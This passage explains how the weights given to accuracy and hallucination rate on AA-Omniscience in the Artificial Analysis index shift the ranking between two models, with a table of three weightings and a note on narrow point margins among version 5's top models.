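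The treatment of wrong answers matters as well. In version 4 of the Artificial Analysis index, according to VentureBeat, accuracy and hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience each had a weight of 6.25%, instead of the current 10% and 5%. The table applies both weightings, and a hypothetical one that counts only accuracy, to two models' scores on version 1.1 of the test. Claude Fable 5.1 has 68% accuracy and a hallucination rate of about 69%, while Gemini 4 Carbon has 59% and 11%:

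| Weighting of accuracy and hallucination rate | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% and 6.25% | 6.2 points | 9.3 points | Gemini, by 3.1 |
| 10% and 5% | 8.4 points | 10.4 points | Gemini, by 2.0 |
| 15% and 0% | 10.2 points | 8.9 points | Claude, by 1.3 |

A difference of two or three points can decide the ranking. When version 5 came out, the top three models scored 58, 57 and 55. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by one point, and 0.4 points of that lead came from HLE-Diamond, where the two differed only on the knowledge half. HLE-Diamond would have contributed 0.8 points to Claude's lead if it had counted only knowledge, and nothing if it had counted only reasoning.
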